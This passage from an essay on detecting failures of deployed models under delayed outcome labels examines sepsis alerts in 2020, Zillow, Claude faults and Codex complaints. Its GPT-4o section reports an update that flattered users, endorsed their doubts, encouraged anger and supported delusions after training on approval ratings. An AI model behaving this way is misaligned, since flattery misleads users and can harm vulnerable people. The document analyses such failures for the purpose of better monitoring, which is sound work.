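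A house-buying company has one signal that arrives within days, the share of owners who accept its offers. If its model starts to overvalue houses, more owners will accept. If acceptances rose from 10 to 20 per cent, and one false alarm per million offers were allowed, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of only about 310 offers. But acceptances also rise when owners need to sell quickly or when a competitor reduces its offers, so somebody would still have to find the cause.

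### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn nurses about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

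| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert rose first, in the week starting on day 7, but only because the hospitals had fewer patients. The number of alerts fell slightly that week and did not leave its earlier range of 863 to 983 a day until the week starting on day 14.

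By the week starting on day 21, the share had more than doubled. About 45 per cent of that increase came from the fall in the number of patients, and the rest from additional alerts. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancellation of planned operations, which left sicker patients in the wards. But they note that the total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, so nurses had more alerts to handle despite having fewer patients.

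A standard drift alarm could have missed this change. If we divide patients only into those with and without an alert, the Population Stability Index is 0.10 for the week starting on day 21 and 0.14 two weeks later, both below the usual threshold of 0.2. Dividing these two groups further could only have raised the index, and might have pushed it over the threshold.

We can't tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become less accurate. Suppose 200 of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct. The alerts would have been just as reliable later if 286 of the 1,363 were correct, but if only 200 were, the share of correct alerts would have fallen from 21 to 15 per cent. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and their study appeared 19 months after the pause. They suggest, citing a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, that the pandemic may have changed the mix of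 patients in a way that made the model work less well, but they do not test this.

The hospital could justify a pause without knowing whether the alerts were correct. Too many alerts interrupt nurses' work even if they are correct, and the hospital could observe this disruption immediately. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong steps for a patient with COVID-19.

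When workload is the problem, a hospital can also reduce the number of alerts without switching off the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined a newer model and found that alerts were most frequent just after admission. In its calculations, suppressing further alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total. This would reduce repeated alerts for the same patient but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

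The share of patients with an alert was still 23 per cent when the records ended, so they do not show whether or when alert levels returned to normal.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

Chat assistants have no outcome label comparable to loan repayment. A programmer may discover within minutes that an answer is wrong, while someone who follows bad personal advice may never connect the result with the assistant. Companies therefore rely on test questions, comparisons between groups of users, and ratings.

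The results of OpenAI's release checks looked good before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model too eager to please. The model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. None of the release checks tested for this behaviour.

A small trial with real users also went well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", mainly in tone and style, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it.

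OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The trial then judged the result partly by similar ratings, so the fast signal and the failure both stemmed from users' approval. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for users.

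The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon reported excessive flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) describes complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore responded three days after the release began, but testers had raised their warning before the release. The break-even condition suggests why even such a weak warning might have been enough to justify keeping the old version. Keeping it gives up little, because most of the service continues. If the new version is worth one unit a day more than the old when it works, and nine units less when it fails, keeping the old one is the better choice once the chance of failure exceeds 1/(1 + 9),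 or 10 per cent.

### Faults in Claude

Anthropic's Claude had several faults in August and September 2025 and more in spring 2026. In both periods the company had changed its own software, so it could date the start of each fault from its records. The 2025 dates come mainly from *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025), and the 2026 dates from *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic), which concerns the company's programming assistant.

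| Fault | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (Sonnet 4) | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Foreign characters and code errors (Opus 4 and 4.1) | 25 August 2025 | 28 August | 2 to 3 |
| The same fault (Sonnet 4) | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Errors in choosing the next word (Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default (Claude Code) | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
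| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning (Claude Code) | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Strict limits on answer length (Claude Code) | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation and did not start investigating until late in the month. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse, and complaints jumped the same day. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests.

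The fault would have been much harder to detect early on, when it affected 0.8 per cent of requests, than later, when it affected 16 per cent. If users mark 1 per cent of normal answers as bad, and 20 per cent of answers from the wrong servers, the fault raises the overall rate from 1 per cent to 1.15 per cent early on, and to 4 per cent later. If the company accepts one false alarm per ten million ratings, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 145,000 ratings for the first increase and 600 for the second.

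A service with millions of users could soon collect 145,000 ratings, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the delay. The formula assumes a constant normal rate of complaints, but the rate varies as new users arrive, people try harder tasks or a complaint spreads on social media. An increase from 1 to 1.15 per cent could easily go unnoticed amid that variation.

Comparing servers at the same moment removes much of this variation. By the same formula, about 38 ratings from the faulty servers would be enough, or some 4,700 from the whole service. The problem was hard to see in the overall rate partly because the fault affected some people repeatedly. After a request went to a wrong server, later ones in the same conversation usually went there too. Some users therefore had a much worse assistant while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed contradictory.

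Users wrote on social media that Claude had become worse at programming, ignoring its own plans and producing bad code (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

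Even after complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic took six days to release a correction. It did not immediately connect the jump with the traffic change made that day. The theoretical calculation of detection time stops at the alarm, because a gate can close before anyone has identified the cause. A company that wants to keep the service running also has to find the fault.

### Test questions with known answers

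In response, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. If the company already knows the right answers, these tests have no label delay. A lender can't do the same, because it can't invent a new applicant and know whether that person will repay. Tests with known answers can detect broken software but not changes in the world.

Tests detect only the problems their questions cover. Before introducing limits on answer length in 2026, Anthropic tested them for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, found a 3 per cent drop for two models, and removed the limits at once.

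The loss of earlier reasoning went undetected because it affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and because two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the same version as the public.

The oldest of the three faults came from a deliberate decision, so detection was not the main difficulty. Internal tests had shown that less reasoning made answers slightly worse but much faster, and Anthropic considered this a good trade. When users disagreed, the company first tried to make the setting easier to find, and it reversed the decision after 34 days. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

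OpenAI ran a similar investigation in October 2025, after users complained about Codex, its programming assistant. The main performance figures showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reports several small causes and no single large one. Older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

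Some of the decline came from how people used the tool. When a conversation became too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and a growing share of sessions reached that point. In tests, results worsened with each summary. Users could therefore get worse answers from an unchanged model because their tasks had changed, a form of covariate shift.

The team also let engineers trace each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. Engineers can then compare servers if enough users send reports.

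### The cases side by side

| Case | Failure began | First signal | Recognition | Response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock funds, 2007 | July to 6 August, depending on the strategy | Daily losses | At once | Position cuts, including on 9 August | Rebound on 10 August; factor portfolios in trouble until December |
| Zillow, 2021 | July to September | Lower estimates of resale prices | Publicly on 2 November | Offers paused by 17 October | None; Zillow closed the business |
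| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | With the first COVID-19 patients, if accuracy fell at all | More patients with alerts, then nurses' reports | Within 3 to 4 weeks | Alerts paused in April | Not recorded |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | Testers' doubts before release | 27 April | New instructions on 27 April, old version from 28 April | About 29 April |
| Claude routing fault, 2025 | 5 August | Users' complaints in early August | Investigation from late August | Fix on 4 September | Complete by 18 September |
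| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March | Users' complaints | Investigation from early March | Three fixes, 7 to 20 April | 20 April |

Only the stock funds acted on final outcomes. The others relied on revised estimates, workload or human judgement, which were available before accuracy could be fully measured. The judgements of nurses and users were useful because they saw what happened after a prediction. A nurse who answers an alert sees the patient, and a programmer runs the code. Their reports therefore contain outcome information, so the theoretical limit on monitors that use only inputs does not apply to them.

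However, the first signal was often ambiguous. The share of patients with an alert rose before the number of alerts did, for a reason unrelated to the model. The labour shortage was a plausible explanation for Zillow's pause in October. Early complaints about Claude resembled those that any large service receives.

The chat companies have the strongest evidence about causes because they know when they changed the software and can undo the change to see whether the problem disappears. No company could undo the pandemic or the forced selling of 2007. The chat cases are therefore a poor guide to failures that begin outside the company, since a lender whose borrowers face higher rents cannot undo the increase.

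### Failures missing from the record

Published reviews cover failures that somebody noticed, and even a dedicated search can miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who publishes as johnzfitch, describes a fault he found in Codex's start-up code and dates the first affected version to 1 October 2025. The Codex team published its review on 31 October without identifying the fault, and he reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after that version appeared. This is his account of his own discovery, but it gives the dates of the software changes.

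Slow changes are also easy to miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell sharply, and the habit became obvious only over several generations of models. A company that compares each version only with the one before it can accept a series of small changes that it would have rejected as a single change. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, as a CUSUM does, avoids this problem.

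Missing cases distort estimates of how long failures last. Suppose failures last 20 days on average, with the same chance of ending on any day, and people notice only those that continue beyond day 20. About 36 per cent of failures are then recorded, and these last 40 days on average. An operator who relied on the published cases would think failures last twice as long as they do, and would overestimate the value of a gate.

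Companies also have little reason to publish false alarms. In August 2024, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude had become less helpful and found no widespread problem, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2024). A year later, Willison (2025) wrote that a confirmed fault in Claude was notable because such complaints often prove unfounded. Nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of users' reports without a count of all surges in complaints, including those that led to nothing. The sepsis case has the same gap, because a hospital that received similar complaints from nurses and left its alerts on would probably not have published an account.

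The accounts also come mostly from the organisations responsible. Companies know their own systems best, but they choose which dates and measurements to release, and they may prefer to blame a technical fault rather than a decision. Outside reports give a partial check. The Decoder's report supports Anthropic's statement that most complaints came in late August, but outsiders can't verify that the routing fault began on 5 August or affected 0.8 per cent of requests.

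### Causes other than late labels

Late labels explain only part of what went wrong in these cases. They matter most for Zillow, which kept buying homes while earlier purchases waited for resale, but the company gave other reasons for closing the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that consistent profits would have required a much larger operation, which would have needed too much capital, made earnings unstable and produced a low return for shareholders. Faster labels might have reduced the write-down, but the business might still not have been worth keeping.

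In 2007, the funds had daily outcomes but could not know whether the selling would continue. The Michigan hospital based its decision on workload, so prompt information about accuracy might not have changed it. OpenAI had a warning before it released its update but gave more weight to users' approval. Anthropic received complaints for weeks before it could trace them to a cause.

To measure the harm caused by label delay alone, an operator would have to compare similar decisions made with early and late labels. Zillow could have listed a random sample of its houses immediately and repaired the rest as usual before listing them. The quick sales would have brought lower prices, but comparing them with earlier quick sales would have shown sooner whether the company had begun to overpay. A chat company can run a similar comparison by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several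 weeks after a release. Complaints from that group would provide a current baseline, which would help the company distinguish a fault in the new version from a change that affected all users.
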